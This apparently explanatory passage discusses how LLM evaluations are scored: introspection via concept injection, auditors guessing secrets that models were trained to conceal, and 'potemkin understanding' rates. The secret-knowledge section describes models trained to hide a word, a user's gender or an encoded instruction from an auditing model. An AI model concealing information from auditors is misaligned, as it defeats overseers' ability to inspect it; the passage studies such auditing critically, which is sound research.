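A model can name the right concept more often than chance without recognising that anyone injected it. Adding a vector for bread to a model's activations makes it more likely to talk about bread, an effect called *steering*. Lederman and Mahowald attribute the correct names in their experiments to steering, and three further results support this view:

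- When they put the injected word into the model's earlier reply, Qwen's correct naming rose from 6% to 24% at one layer. Its detection rate rose by at most 11 points at any layer.
- When they stopped the injection before the model began to answer, detection changed little, but at later layers the model mentioned the concept much less often.
- Wrong names appeared about 12 words into a response, while correct names appeared after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. The injection may need time to push the model away from its default guess.

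The shuffled control can't distinguish steering from recognition, since both make answers depend on the injected concept. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues removed the vector before asking the question, which rules out ongoing steering, but they accept that the earlier injection may have lasting effects that the model doesn't recognise.

A model that detects a change to its internal states may simply be detecting anomalies in general, without any special sensitivity to those states. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) suggest this explanation in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, where they found that models could not reliably distinguish changes to their internal states from changes to their input.

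It therefore helps to report detection and naming separately. The *introspection rate* in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* combines them:

introspection rate = share of injections detected × share of those named correctly

When the researchers removed a refusal-related pattern from Gemma 3 27B's activations, the introspection rate rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. The gain came from detection, which rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while the share of detected concepts that the model named correctly fell slightly, from about 43% to 38%. Almost any consistent grading rule would therefore show a large gain here.

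### Guesses at a hidden word or trait

In other tests, the model being studied conceals something and a second model, the *auditor*, has to guess it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to keep a secret and scored the auditor's guesses in different ways:

| Secret | Auditor's task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A word, such as "gold" | one open guess | right or wrong |
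| The user's gender | one choice between two options | right or wrong |
| An encoded instruction, such as to reply in Polish | five open guesses | GPT-4 rates each guess for similarity in meaning, and the best rating counts |

Strict scoring suits the first task because the secret is a particular word. An auditor that guesses "precious metal" is close but has not found the word. On the gender task, an auditor that always guesses "female" scores 50%, because the researchers averaged the results over models that had learned each gender.

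An instruction can be worded in many ways, so the third task needs a grader that recognises meaning. But counting only the best of five guesses makes the scoring more lenient. If GPT-4 gave a high rating to 5% of wrong guesses, and its errors were independent, the chance that at least one of five wrong guesses would get a high rating is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. An auditor can also spread its guesses over several possibilities, much like a model that answers "honesty or fairness".

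These scores are therefore better for comparing methods under the same rule than for estimating how often an auditor would find a secret in practice. The researchers compared each method with an auditor that saw only an ordinary conversation and had the same number of guesses. They also gave the auditor information from a model without the secret, which generally did not help. Like shuffling, this control breaks the link between the evidence and the right answer.

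### Correct definitions and wrong uses

Mancoridis and colleagues say a model has *potemkin understanding* when it can define a concept but not use it. The term comes from the fake villages of the Potemkin legend.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines an *interpretation* of a concept as a function f that marks each possible example or definition as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f*. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions that a person can answer correctly only if their interpretation is f*. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers every question in the keystone correctly but its interpretation differs from f* elsewhere.

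The keystone in the experiment was a single question asking for a definition. The models answered it correctly 94.2% of the time, and then had to use the concepts in three ways. The *potemkin rate* is how often models failed these tasks after defining the concept correctly.

| Task | Overall potemkin rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | 0.47–0.66 |
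| Produce an example under given constraints | 0.40 | 0.23–0.62 |
| Edit an example so that it fits or doesn't fit | 0.40 | 0.29–0.52 |

The potemkin rate in the first row is twice the error rate. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on a yes-or-no question, so doubling the error rate makes guessing count as 1. A potemkin rate of 0.55 therefore means that models were wrong on about 27% of these questions.

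The doubling also magnifies errors in the answer key. If 10% of the key's labels were wrong, a model that classified every example correctly would have a potemkin rate of 0.20. This matters most for the psychological biases, where behavioural scientists labelled 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask if they are overreacting. Whether a post shows the sunk cost fallacy can be a matter of judgement, whereas a program can check many game theory answers.

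The grading methods also varied across the rest of the study. The researchers graded the definitions and the literary examples. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples for the classification task, and a program checked the ones models produced. The experts graded models' examples of psychological biases by majority vote.

Two kinds of grading error could raise the potemkin rate. If graders accept a vague definition, the model's later failures look like potemkin understanding even though it never defined the concept properly. If they reject a valid example, a model that understands the concept seems unable to use it. A second group of experts could estimate both effects by grading a sample of definitions and examples without knowing which model wrote them.

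The argument also assumes that people who can define a concept can use it. A person might recite the definition of a Shakespearean sonnet and still write a bad one. Giving people the same definition and the same tasks would show how much of the gap between defining and using a concept is particular to language models.

### One word with several concepts

Mancoridis and colleagues assume that each concept has one correct interpretation. This is reasonable for a haiku, but less so for honesty. Two people can both answer "honesty" in the car seller example but mean different things. One may think honesty forbids only false statements, while the other thinks it also forbids leaving someone with a false belief.

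| What the seller does (invented cases) | Narrow concept | Broad concept |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that the failing engine is in perfect condition | dishonest | dishonest |
| Doesn't mention the failing engine | not dishonest | dishonest |
| Truthfully says "It started first time today" to hide the fault | not dishonest | dishonest |

Naming surveys can't reveal when two people mean different things by "honesty", because both count towards the agreement on that word. Brennan described a similar problem with computer commands, where people who used the same word often meant different things.

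The same problem affects tests of language models. A model might name honesty correctly and then judge that the silent seller did nothing dishonest. An answer key based on the broad concept would count this as a failure to use the concept. But if the model's verdicts fit the narrow concept in all three cases, it is applying a definition that many people share. If it condemns the silent seller but excuses the one who lies about the engine, neither concept explains its verdicts, which is stronger evidence that it doesn't understand honesty.

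Evaluators can distinguish these possibilities by choosing cases where the concepts imply different verdicts and comparing the model's verdicts with those each concept implies. They should also ask for the model's definition in a separate conversation, so that it can't adjust the definition to fit its verdicts. If the test requires the broad concept, the question needs to specify it. Otherwise the score partly measures whether the model shares the test makers' meaning of the word.
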